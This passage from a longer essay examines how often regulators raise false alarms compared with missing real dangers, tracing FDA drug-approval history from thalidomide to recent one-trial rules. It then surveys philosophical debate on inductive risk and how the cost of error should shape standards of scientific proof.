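Much of the gap between the two headline figures comes from what each study counts:

| What is counted | False | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accusations examined by Hansen and Tickner | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Only their real risks and false positives | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| The same, with every unregulated alarm counted as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Mazur's warnings | 13 | 31 | 42% |

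The 5% figure depends on how careful critics were about what they called a false alarm. Their complaints included global warming, the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. Another 88 complaints as poor as these would have halved the figure to about 2%, without any change in how regulators behaved.

Leaving out the unresolved and disputed cases gives 12.5%, which is closer to an error rate but still not a rate for regulation. Hansen and Tickner required evidence of hazard and exposure to count a risk as real, but not that anyone had regulated it. If authorities had acted on only 20 of the 28 real risks, false positives would make up 4 of the 24 regulated cases, or about 17%.

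Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them, so the fairest comparison includes the unregulated alarms. Treating all 11 as false raises the share of false alarms to 35%, which is too high because some of the dangers were real. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, gave many women serious infections before its manufacturer stopped selling it in the United States in 1974. Tris, a flame retardant in children's pyjamas, damaged genetic material and caused cancer in animals. It was not really an unregulated alarm, because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned it from children's clothing in 1977, although a court later overturned the ban on procedural grounds. Counting these two as real reduces the share to 13 in 43, or 30%.

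That is reasonably close to Mazur's 42%, given how few cases there are, but the agreement may be partly luck because the samples come from different sources and have different biases. A list of alleged false positives leaves out undisputed dangers, such as thalidomide, which makes regulators look worse than they are, though this is offset to some extent by the omission of needless rules that nobody complained about.

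Alarms that don't lead to regulation can also do a lot of harm, although the definition excludes them from the count. After the false alarm about the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine in 1998, the share of two-year-olds in England who had received it fell to about 80%. In 2012 and 2013, a measles outbreak around Swansea, in Wales, infected more than a thousand people, many of them older children who had missed the vaccine during the scare. Hansen and Tickner are right that no regulator caused this, but a scientist deciding whether to issue a warning should consider such harm, so Mazur's count is more relevant to that decision.

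### What an accurate count would need

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced" because they are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". But their study can't show which error is more common. They counted false positives among cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, while the European Environment Agency's editors chose the false negatives one by one as instructive examples.

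A low rate of false positives in the past also wouldn't show that the rate would stay low under a more precautionary policy. Hansen and Tickner themselves say that American regulators have faced slow procedures, court challenges and demands for cost-benefit analysis, and that regulation has concentrated on avoiding false positives. If so, we should expect to find few false positives. Suppose regulators act only when a danger is at least 90% likely, and the probabilities of the dangers they act on are spread evenly between 90% and 100%. On average, 5% of their rules will be needless. If they instead act when a danger is at least 10% likely, and the probabilities are spread evenly between 10% and 100%, the share rises to 45%.

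The lower threshold could still be the better policy. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a needless rule, regulators should act once the probability that the danger is real reaches 10%. A very low rate of false positives might therefore mean they are waiting too long. This is a better argument for precaution than the one Hansen and Tickner make, but it means accepting that precaution would produce many more false alarms.

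A fair measure would start from a complete list, such as every restriction the FDA placed on a food ingredient between 1960 and 1990, from which researchers could draw cases at random. Before looking at the later evidence for each case, they would write down the danger the agency described at the time and how large the agency said it was. This would keep them from later treating a warning about tinned tuna as a warning about mercury in general.

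The sample would have to be much larger than those used so far. If the true rate were about 12.5%, researchers would need roughly 170 settled cases to measure it to within five percentage points. They could include unresolved cases, instead of dropping them, by asking several experts to each estimate the probability that the danger was real. They would also have to record how much harm each measure did, since one needless evacuation can do more harm than a hundred needless labels.

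Researchers could use the same agency's files to sample suspected dangers that it considered and decided not to regulate. By following these up, they could estimate a rate of missed dangers to compare fairly with the rate of needless rules. They would also have to include products that the agency refused to approve or approved late. A product that never reaches the market seldom causes a health scare, so a search for "health scares" and "over-regulation" would probably miss most needless refusals.

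## Why do the costs of an overcautious drug regulator go unseen?

A drug regulator raises a false alarm when it keeps a good medicine off the market to guard against a danger that isn't there, and it misses a warning when it approves a harmful one. Statisticians usually reverse these labels, because a trial tests whether a drug works. Chaudhuri and Lo, for example, call approving an ineffective and possibly dangerous therapy a false positive, and rejecting a good one a false negative.

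The harm from approving a dangerous drug is usually easier to trace than the harm from delaying a useful one. A patient who dies of heart disease while a useful drug awaits approval looks like any other patient who dies of heart disease.

Suppose the two errors do equal harm, but people blame the regulator for every harmful approval and only one in ten undue delays. To minimize blame, the regulator will then keep out any drug with more than a 9% chance of being harmful, the threshold worked out earlier, although patients would be better off with any drug more likely to be good than harmful.

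### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In September 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The drug already had approval in Canada and 20 European and African countries, according to Clarke in *50 Years Ago*. Under a 1938 law, the company had to show only that the drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. She thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more. Her delay must have looked like plain obstruction to the company until November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs.

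The FDA estimates that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The United States largely escaped, but the company had given 1,200 doctors there 2.5 million tablets as an experiment. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that about 20,000 Americans received the drug this way and that ten babies were born deformed as a result. The doctors did not legally have to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

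Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies for years, and his bill to regulate them was making little progress. In July 1962 newspapers reported Kelsey's refusal, and President Kennedy signed a much stronger version of the bill that October. Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that it worked. They also needed the FDA's permission to test drugs on people.

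Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, object that the new requirements would not have prevented a disaster like thalidomide. They are right about the requirement to prove effectiveness, since thalidomide worked well as a sedative. But the rules on experiments would probably have protected some of the 20,000 Americans whose doctors gave them the drug.

The number of new drugs reaching American patients fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. Critics called the resulting delay the "drug lag" and blamed the law.

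### Britain and the United States

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, measured the lag by comparing the United States with Britain, which had similar medical standards but looser drug regulation after 1962. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, covered the years 1962 to 1971. The book with Lasagna gives the full count of 180 drugs:

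| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in both countries, but here first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead for those drugs | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Sold only here by the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |

The other 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year.

A count like this can't show whether Americans were worse off, because some of the missing drugs may have been useless or dangerous. Wardell and Lasagna therefore looked at particular drugs, including sleeping pills. Britain approved a benzodiazepine as a sleeping pill five years before the United States did, and benzodiazepines are much safer in an overdose than the barbiturates they replaced. Wardell and Lasagna estimate that sedatives and sleeping pills accidentally killed at least 3,700 Americans in those five years, and that a third of these deaths were preventable. They note that a new drug that killed so many people would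 count as a major disaster, while deaths from the lack of a drug had "gone unremarked".

The estimate of about 1,200 preventable deaths assumes that Americans would have switched to the safer pills as readily as New Zealanders did. The FDA was only partly responsible, because American doctors could also have prescribed Valium, a benzodiazepine already on sale for other purposes. But the agency discouraged them from doing so, and a doctor who prescribed a drug for an unapproved purpose was in a weaker position if a patient sued.

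The best-known example is the beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Propranolol reached Britain in about 1965 and the United States three years later, but at first the FDA approved it only for relatively minor uses. The FDA took another five years to approve it for angina, the chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart, and in 1975 had still not approved it for high blood pressure. Other beta blockers were not available in the United States at all, including some that suited patients with asthma who could not take propranolol.

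Wardell's 1979 *More Regulation or Better Therapies* estimated that practolol, one of the missing beta blockers, could save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors gave it to people who had already had a heart attack. If that is even roughly right, each year of delay killed about as many Americans as the number of children thalidomide harmed worldwide.

Practolol was an awkward choice because it had damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of their abdomens, and its maker had withdrawn it from general use in Britain in 1975. Wardell knew it was toxic but thought the benefit far outweighed the harm. He was right about beta blockers in general. In 1981 a Norwegian trial found that timolol, another beta blocker, reduced deaths after a heart attack by more than a third, and the FDA approved it for this use the same year. Sweden had approved a similar drug for the same use about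 five years earlier, on weaker evidence.

The unseen harm from a delay is easy to misjudge. Wardell also complained that in 1969 an FDA official had stopped a company from testing whether aspirin prevents deaths after a heart attack. The government began its own $16 million trial five years later, and he expected it to show how much harm the delay had done. The results, released in 1980, showed no reduction in deaths. Later analyses that pooled several trials did find a benefit, and the FDA approved aspirin for these patients in 1985. An estimate of the harm from the delay would therefore have been zero in 1980 and large in 1985.

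The lag had causes besides the 1962 law. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff told Seidman that one official who could block approvals distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs. Approvals resumed after the agency changed its managers. Wardell told Congress in 1974 that the FDA had improved markedly, although his later counts still showed Britain well ahead.

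The lag behind Europe has since reversed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet review deadlines. Nicholas Downing and his colleagues found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the drugs approved in both places, 64% were approved first in the United States. By 2011–15 the gap had widened, with the FDA taking 306 days and the European agency 383.

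Companies may apply first in the United States because drug prices are higher there, so regulators don't deserve all the credit. These figures also leave out the years of trials before a company applies. If American and European regulators both demand too much evidence, comparing them will show no lag.

### The drugs nobody could name

International comparisons also leave out drugs that no company developed because proving their worth would have cost too much. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to include these drugs in a 1973 study, which Seidman describes. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped once doctors found out. He compared demand soon after each drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference.

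He concluded that few of the drugs had been useless, so the law saved patients only about $100 million a year. He estimated that having fewer new drugs and less information about them caused a loss of $300 million to $400 million a year, and that weaker competition added another $50 million. The net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that doctors stop prescribing drugs that don't work. Many patients get better on their own, and a doctor can easily credit the drug. At a 1973 Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they should almost never use it.

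The FDA also objected that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, although Peltzman's model allowed for this, and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the choice of important drugs was highly subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list did show a significant change. An economist working for a government review panel later judged the evidence too weak for firm conclusions about the law's overall effect on consumers, which seems fair.

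Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name "just one significant drug entity" that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman mentioned two beta blockers, but said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his argument depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. Nelson replied that Peltzman then had no case. A family harmed by thalidomide could have brought photographs to the hearing, but nobody could testify about a drug that had never been developed.

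Peltzman also estimated that if the first three effective tuberculosis drugs had arrived two years later, 13,000 more Americans would have died.

### A reputation for saying no

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, told Congress in 1974 that his staff could find no congressional hearing in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years, he said, that his staff had not tried to count them. That year a House subcommittee accused the FDA of breaking the law by approving propranolol for angina, a decision the agency had based on 13 studies.

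*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team reviewed the first human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but would not sign the approval. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". The FDA approved the insulin in 1982 after about five months, so the supervisor did not delay it for long. Miller counts the 1976 swine flu vaccine among the FDA's harmful approvals. The vaccination programme can therefore count as both a false alarm about the flu and a missed warning about the vaccine.

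Some FDA scientists complained of the opposite pressure. In 1974 eleven of them told Congress that their superiors always supported them when they wanted to approve a drug, and often harassed them when they raised doubts. A later investigation found that managers had used improper methods to sideline several reviewers. It found that the managers acted because they sincerely thought these reviewers were too hostile to drug companies, not because the industry controlled them.

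*Protection without Capture*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), gives the fullest account of why the agency might delay even when nobody is pressuring it. Carpenter assumes that regulators guard their reputation for keeping the public safe, which helps them win public support, recruit good staff and fend off politicians. Approving a dangerous drug damages this reputation, and an approval is hard to take back, while each month of waiting brings more information. A rational agency will therefore keep waiting for some time after the drug's expected benefits exceed its expected harm.

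Suppose a drug would be in use for ten years. There is an 80% chance that it is good and does 1 unit of good a year, and a 20% chance that it is bad and does 2 units of harm a year. A study will settle the question in one year. The average results are:

- Approve now and never withdraw: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Wait a year, then approve only if good: 0.8 × 9 = 7.2
- Approve now, and withdraw after a year if bad: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6

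Waiting is much better than an approval that nobody can reverse, but slightly worse than one that the agency can easily reverse. If the agency also loses more than 2 units of reputation by withdrawing a drug, though, waiting is better for the agency but still worse for patients. This is a good argument for Wardell's proposal to approve drugs earlier and watch them more closely afterwards. The argument assumes that the study goes ahead, which is harder once patients can get the drug without joining a trial.

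Carpenter doesn't regard the FDA's concern for its reputation as a vice. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007 draft) says it is plausible that a powerful agency in a democracy should be known for trust and expertise. Doctors can rely on an FDA approval partly because companies fear the agency. But Carpenter also told the Harvard Gazette ("Peering into gearworks of FDA," 2010) that the most vivid event in building this reputation was Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. An agency whose most famous success was keeping a drug off the market has little reason to worry about being known as slow.

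### Patients who knew what they were waiting for

If regulators are too cautious because nobody sees the victims of delay, they are likely to move faster when the victims are visible. In 1970 the FDA approved L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, unusually early, and Wardell says it is widely acknowledged that congressmen with the disease had pressed for its approval.

In the late 1980s many people with AIDS knew which drugs were in trials and that they would probably die before the FDA approved any of them. They were often young and well organised. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters from ACT UP and other groups surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some carried cardboard tombstones blaming the agency for deaths from AIDS, and police arrested about 175 people.

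Later that month the FDA issued rules that let it approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after the second of the usual three phases of trials. In 1989 patients who could not join a trial began to receive the experimental AIDS drug ddI. In 1992 the FDA created "accelerated approval", which allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a higher count of immune cells, while it runs further trials.

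The timing fits the visibility explanation well, but the protests were not the only cause. The FDA had already widened access to experimental drugs in 1987, and a White House task force on deregulation had asked for faster approvals before the protest in Maryland. AIDS was nearly always fatal and had almost no treatment, so faster approval would have been justified even without the protests.

Carpenter (2002) compared many diseases and found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had a wealthy patient organisation and received more media coverage, after allowing for many clinical differences. Which party controlled Congress or the White House made no apparent difference. Patients with a rare or embarrassing disease may therefore wait longer for reasons unrelated to their medical need.

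Some AIDS activists later became more cautious. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve the drug saquinavir until a larger trial had shown whether it helped. The group's members had found that early access left patients taking drugs without knowing whether they worked.

### How often should a useless drug pass?

The FDA normally accepts a trial result if a useless drug would have had no more than a 2.5% chance of producing it. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked in a 2019 paper whether the same limit makes sense for every disease. They weighed the harm side effects do to patients who take a useless drug against the harm the disease does to patients denied a good one. Then, using American data on the burden of each disease, they looked for the error rate and trial size that would minimise total harm.

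For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best error rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By these estimates, the FDA is far too strict about drugs for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient about drugs for prostate cancer.

A simplified version shows where such different answers come from. Suppose companies test 2,000 drugs, half of which work, in trials large enough to detect 90% of the good ones at the usual limit. For a severe disease, let rejecting a good drug be ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For a mild disease, let it be the other way round. Changing only the error rate gives these results, with the less serious error counting as 1 unit of harm:

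| Disease | Error rate | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.5% | 25 | 100 | 1,025 |
| Severe | 18% (best) | 181 | 10 | About 280 |
| Mild | 2.5% | 25 | 100 | 350 |
| Mild | 1% (best) | 10 | 181 | About 280 |

The case for lower standards depends heavily on how many of the drugs work. If only one in ten does, most of the drugs approved at an error rate of 18% would be useless (about 326, compared with 198 good ones). Lower standards might also encourage companies to test less promising drugs. An approved drug that doesn't work still costs money and may keep patients from taking something better.

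### What faster approval has let through

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 after a six-month review. A trial published the next year found more heart attacks among people taking it than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial comparing it with a placebo also found a higher risk. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

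It took five years to establish this because heart attacks are common, and no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused. Doctors had noticed thalidomide's effects sooner because the limb defects it caused are otherwise very rare. So the victims of a harmful approval can be just as hard to identify as the victims of a delay, and a regulator that worries only about visible harm will not be cautious enough about drugs that make a common illness more common. Graham told the Senate that the FDA had resisted his warnings. Carpenter's account could explain that too, because an agency has its reputation to protect when somebody questions its approval of a drug.

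Accelerated approval has also let through drugs that may not help. In 2024, Ian Liu and his colleagues reported on 46 such approvals for cancer drugs, all more than five years old. Later trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them, and the companies had withdrawn 10. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, stayed on sale until 2023, four years after a large trial found that it didn't work. The women who took it without benefit are about as hard to see as patients who never received a good drug.

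The evidence on whether fast reviews miss dangers is mixed. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported more safety problems with drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. The FDA disputed their data, and the researchers published corrected estimates. But Downing and his colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 among 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. They also found that safety problems were about half as common among drugs reviewed in less than 200 days. So rushing to meet a deadline may be risky, but a short review is not necessarily risky, perhaps because drugs that are reviewed quickly tend to have the clearest evidence.

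Tomas Philipson and his colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews after 1992 saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at no more than 56,000 years. The comparison supports faster review, although it leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

### One trial or two

The 1962 law requires "investigations", in the plural, and the FDA long took this to mean at least two successful trials. Wardell describes a problem this caused in the 1970s, when a single trial at 14 clinics found that a drug reduced deaths from a form of encephalitis, a brain infection, from 70% to less than 30%. A second trial would have meant giving some patients a placebo and letting them die to confirm the result, so the FDA found a way around its own rule.

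In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his colleague Vinay Prasad announced that the agency would normally require only one trial, backed by other evidence, to approve a drug. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because Congress had explicitly allowed it in 1997 and the FDA had already approved many cancer drugs that way. In September 2025 the agency had also made it easier to approve treatments for very rare genetic diseases based on one small trial.

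A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the usual limit, but a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. A good drug with a 90% chance of passing one trial has an 81% chance of passing both. For the 2,000 drugs in the example above, requiring one trial instead of two would mean approving about 24 more useless drugs and 90 more good ones. One trial is therefore the better rule unless approving a useless drug does nearly four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The supporting evidence should improve the odds, if reviewers have time to examine it. In 2025 the government announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs, and Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* quotes the former commissioner Robert Califf as saying that "the FDA as we've known it is finished".

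The agency has become stricter about some vaccines. In May 2025 it said it would want new randomised trials before approving Covid-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. The difference could be partly because a healthy person injured by a vaccine is easy to identify, while nobody can tell which vaccinated people would otherwise have fallen seriously ill. But the risk from Covid-19 had also fallen a lot by then, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had campaigned against vaccines for years.

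## Should scientists let the cost of error decide how much proof they need?

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat would have regulators approve drugs for deadly diseases on weaker evidence than drugs for milder ones. This approach is natural for a regulator, whose job is to decide what people may sell. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should do the same when deciding what counts as a finding. They call the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis and the harm that follows.

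### Poisons and belt buckles

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument that they should:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
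5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

People would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had been that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was enough.

A later paper, *Inductive Risk*, separates two claims that step 4 combines. The first is that science's own standards don't settle how much evidence is enough. The second is that social values may settle it instead. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by leaving the decision to each field's conventions.

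### Vaccine for a child or a monkey

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it very likely, but not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A vet might reasonably give it to a pet monkey even though a doctor wouldn't give it to a child. If the scientist accepts the batch as safe, the doctor may rely on a verdict that is too lax for children, but rejecting it would deprive the vet of a usable vaccine. Because no single standard suits both uses, Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and let each user decide.

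Rudner had already answered this by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 1,000, and so must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also noted that physics textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities.

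In practice the regress may not matter much. If the chance of a danger is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, anyone who has to act today can treat it as 5%. The risk researcher Brian MacGillivray used this kind of reasoning to defend Jeffrey in his 2019 paper *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. He added that assessors can say how much they expect new data to change their estimate.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments. One reason is that advisers can't always choose the form of their reports. On the IPCC's scale, for example, "extremely unlikely" covers chances up to 5% and "very unlikely" up to 10%. An author who thinks a disaster has roughly a 5% chance must pick one, and the choice may affect how worried readers are.

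### Three readings of the same slides

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds value judgements at an earlier stage, before anyone has a probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave female rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. A pathologist re-read the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven others did so in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted these numbers of rats with tumours:

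| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The share of rats with tumours was higher at the middle dose than among undosed rats by 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in the 1980 reading and 16 in the 1990 reading. The 1990 reading roughly halved the apparent danger, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result.

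The seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify many of the growths, so they voted and called a majority of four a consensus. Douglas argues that somebody has to decide how to classify borderline slides. Counting them as tumours risks needless regulation, and not counting them risks leaving the public exposed. A regulator who sees only the final figures can't make that choice, so Jeffrey's division of labour fails.

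Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, because a tendency to see too many tumours would then affect dosed and undosed rats alike and largely cancel out. But the livers of rats on the two higher doses were visibly poisoned, so the pathologists could recognise those rats.

The example shows that judgement affected the result, but not that anybody weighed public health against industry's costs. Pathologists had adopted a new system for classifying rat-liver growths in the 1980s, which may explain part of the drop. The pathologists could also have reported the borderline slides separately, so that regulators could calculate the risk both ways.

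The choice of model made an even larger difference. Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much of it as countries that assumed it doesn't, such as the United States. The rat study was too small to settle the question. Even if undosed rats never got tumours, a dose that caused them in one rat in 100 would have a 60% chance of causing none among 50 rats.

Douglas thinks values matter little in science when a mistake is almost impossible or would affect nobody outside the field. They also can't replace evidence. A scientist may demand less proof of a danger because missing it would be terrible, but shouldn't believe a chemical is safe just because they want it to be.

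### The case for a lower standard of proof

Talbot Page considered missing a toxic chemical a more serious error than a false alarm. In *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, he describes "zero-infinity" dilemmas, in which the chance of harm is tiny but the potential harm is enormous, and points out that toxicity tests often miss real effects. Suppose 20% of the chemicals a laboratory tests are harmful, and its test detects only 30% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. A chemical that passes still has a 16% chance of being harmful, compared with 20% before the test, so passing is only weak evidence of safety.

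The philosopher Carl Cranor argued in 1993 that the usual statistical conventions produce too many missed dangers relative to false alarms, and estimated that the missed dangers cost society more. He later wrote about both errors with Kristin Shrader-Frechette and John Lemons in *The Precautionary Principle* (1997).

Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, accepts that scientists doing pure research should work hardest to avoid false positives, since only knowledge is at stake. Criminal courts similarly would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. She thinks neither is a good model for decisions about industrial hazards. Criminal law protects the accused as the more vulnerable party, but the public is more vulnerable when a chemical is dangerous. Ordinary people have less information than the manufacturer and less money to protect themselves, and they can seldom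 prove what caused a cancer. The manufacturer also gets most of the benefit, and people who die from the exposure can't be compensated. She therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expose the public to the risk, though she allows that the facts of a particular case may outweigh this.

One of her examples is the fungicide ethylene dibromide. American assessors established in 1973 that it causes cancer, but limits on it in food came more than a decade later. Industry then switched to methyl bromide, a closely related chemical that nobody had regulated. She called the substitute "almost certainly highly carcinogenic", but the World Health Organization's cancer agency later found too little evidence to classify it. She may still have been right to want precautions, since a chemical can be dangerous enough to restrict even if it isn't almost certain to cause cancer.

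Her argument works best when a false alarm harms only the manufacturer. MacGillivray objects that philosophers in this debate routinely assume this is so, although needless rules can also use up public money that would have saved lives elsewhere. In drug regulation, both errors harm patients, so the regulator can't use a rule of protecting the more vulnerable party to decide which error to avoid.

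The lawyer David Adelman suggests using "equivalence testing" to shift the burden of proof without abandoning ordinary statistics. Scientists start by presuming that a chemical is harmful, and drop the presumption only if the data are inconsistent with it. Someone still has to decide how small an effect must be to count as harmless.

### Whose stakes?

A scientist who adjusts the standard of proof to the stakes also has to decide whose stakes to use. In *Epistemic risk paternalism*, the philosopher Stephen John (2019) describes the problem of "epistemic risk misalignment", where scientists settle doubtful points by values their audience doesn't share. A reader who doesn't know those values can't correct for them.

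In his earlier paper *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, John uses research on neonicotinoids, insecticides that may harm bees, to argue that Rudner's reasoning doesn't apply to public communication. He proposes a fixed, high standard of proof for public scientific claims instead. If the standard satisfies the most demanding listeners, everyone can rely on what scientists say without asking about their politics.

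Jeffrey's objection about the monkeys applies here too, because listeners who need less proof will miss things they would have wanted to know. John can reply, correctly, that a scientist who says nothing hasn't told anybody that a chemical is safe. But the public may well take silence as reassurance, and scientists would not announce a danger when the evidence for it was decent but incomplete. John's argument still lets scientists say more in private to a regulator whose needs they know.

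Gregor Betz, another philosopher, proposed in 2013 that scientists should hedge instead of keeping quiet. A scientist who can't establish that a chemical causes cancer may be able to establish that it might cause cancer, or that the risk lies within a certain range. A sufficiently hedged claim is about as certain as the everyday facts everyone relies on, so nobody needs to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. For choices like those in the dioxin study, scientists can run several models and report how the answer changes.

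However, hedged claims can become useless. Nobody could dispute that a chemical has between a 0% and a 100% chance of being harmful. Scientists must decide when to stop hedging, and Rudner could say that the decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Still, misjudging whether a range is wide enough will usually do less damage than misjudging whether a chemical is safe.

MacGillivray goes further and says that risk assessors have a moral duty to be neutral about values. He thinks Rudner's followers wrongly treat risk assessment as a series of verdicts on whether things are safe. American law once came close to treating it that way, with a clause that banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause became unworkable as chemists found traces of more and more carcinogens in food, some far more potent than others. Modern assessors mostly estimate how large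 a risk is, and governments then compare the possible responses.

The harm a mistake does also depends on how the government responds to the assessment. Overestimating the risk of a flood does little harm if the government only improves its evacuation plans, but a great deal if it moves a town. An assessor who doesn't know which response the government is considering can't say how bad an error would be.

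MacGillivray concedes that a full analysis of uncertainty is expensive and seldom possible. He also points out that assessors have less freedom than Douglas supposes, because official rules often prescribe their methods. But he accepts that such rules partly move the value judgement to the institutions that write them.

### A 5% chance of severe harm

Suppose an assessment body thinks there is a 5% chance that a food additive does severe harm. One regulator considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a needless ban, so its threshold for a ban is a 1% chance of harm. Another considers it 9 times as bad, so its threshold is 10%. Both accept the 5% estimate, but only the first should ban the additive.

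If the assessors follow Rudner and give a single verdict, it will be wrong for one of the regulators. Suppose a needless ban costs 1 unit in either country. A warning then leaves the sceptical regulator 0.5 units worse off on average than silence would, while silence leaves the cautious one 4 units worse off than a warning would, so the assessors should warn. But the sceptical regulator may want more proof because a ban would cost 11 times as much in its country, not because it cares less about the danger. In that case a warning leaves it 5.5 units worse off on average, and silence is better overall. The assessors therefore need to know why the regulators disagree to choose well.

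Shrader-Frechette would probably side with the cautious regulator, since a manufacturer who can't show that the chance of severe harm is below 5% has hardly met the burden of proof. Page and Cranor would agree if they thought a miss was more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The sceptical regulator could reject either argument without disputing any of the science.

Under John's proposal, much depends on how high the fixed standard is. If it were 95% certainty, the assessors could announce that the additive was safe, which would badly mislead the cautious regulator. If it were 99%, they couldn't call the additive either safe or dangerous. They could still announce the 5% chance of danger if the evidence for that figure were good enough, but otherwise the cautious regulator would hear nothing about a risk five times its threshold.

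Jeffrey would report the 5%, and each regulator could act on its own values. If a different reading of some borderline slides would change the estimate to 2% or 12%, Betz would report that range. The cautious regulator should ban the additive at any estimate in that range. The sceptical regulator would learn that its decision depends on the slides, and that it might be worth paying to have them re-examined.

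MacGillivray would also ask what else the regulators could do. Suppose the sceptical regulator estimates that a ban costs 10 units and would avert 100 units of harm if the danger is real. The ban is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is at least 10%. A warning label that costs 1 unit and would avert 50 is worthwhile if the chance is at least 2%. The two regulators may therefore disagree about the ban but both want the label.

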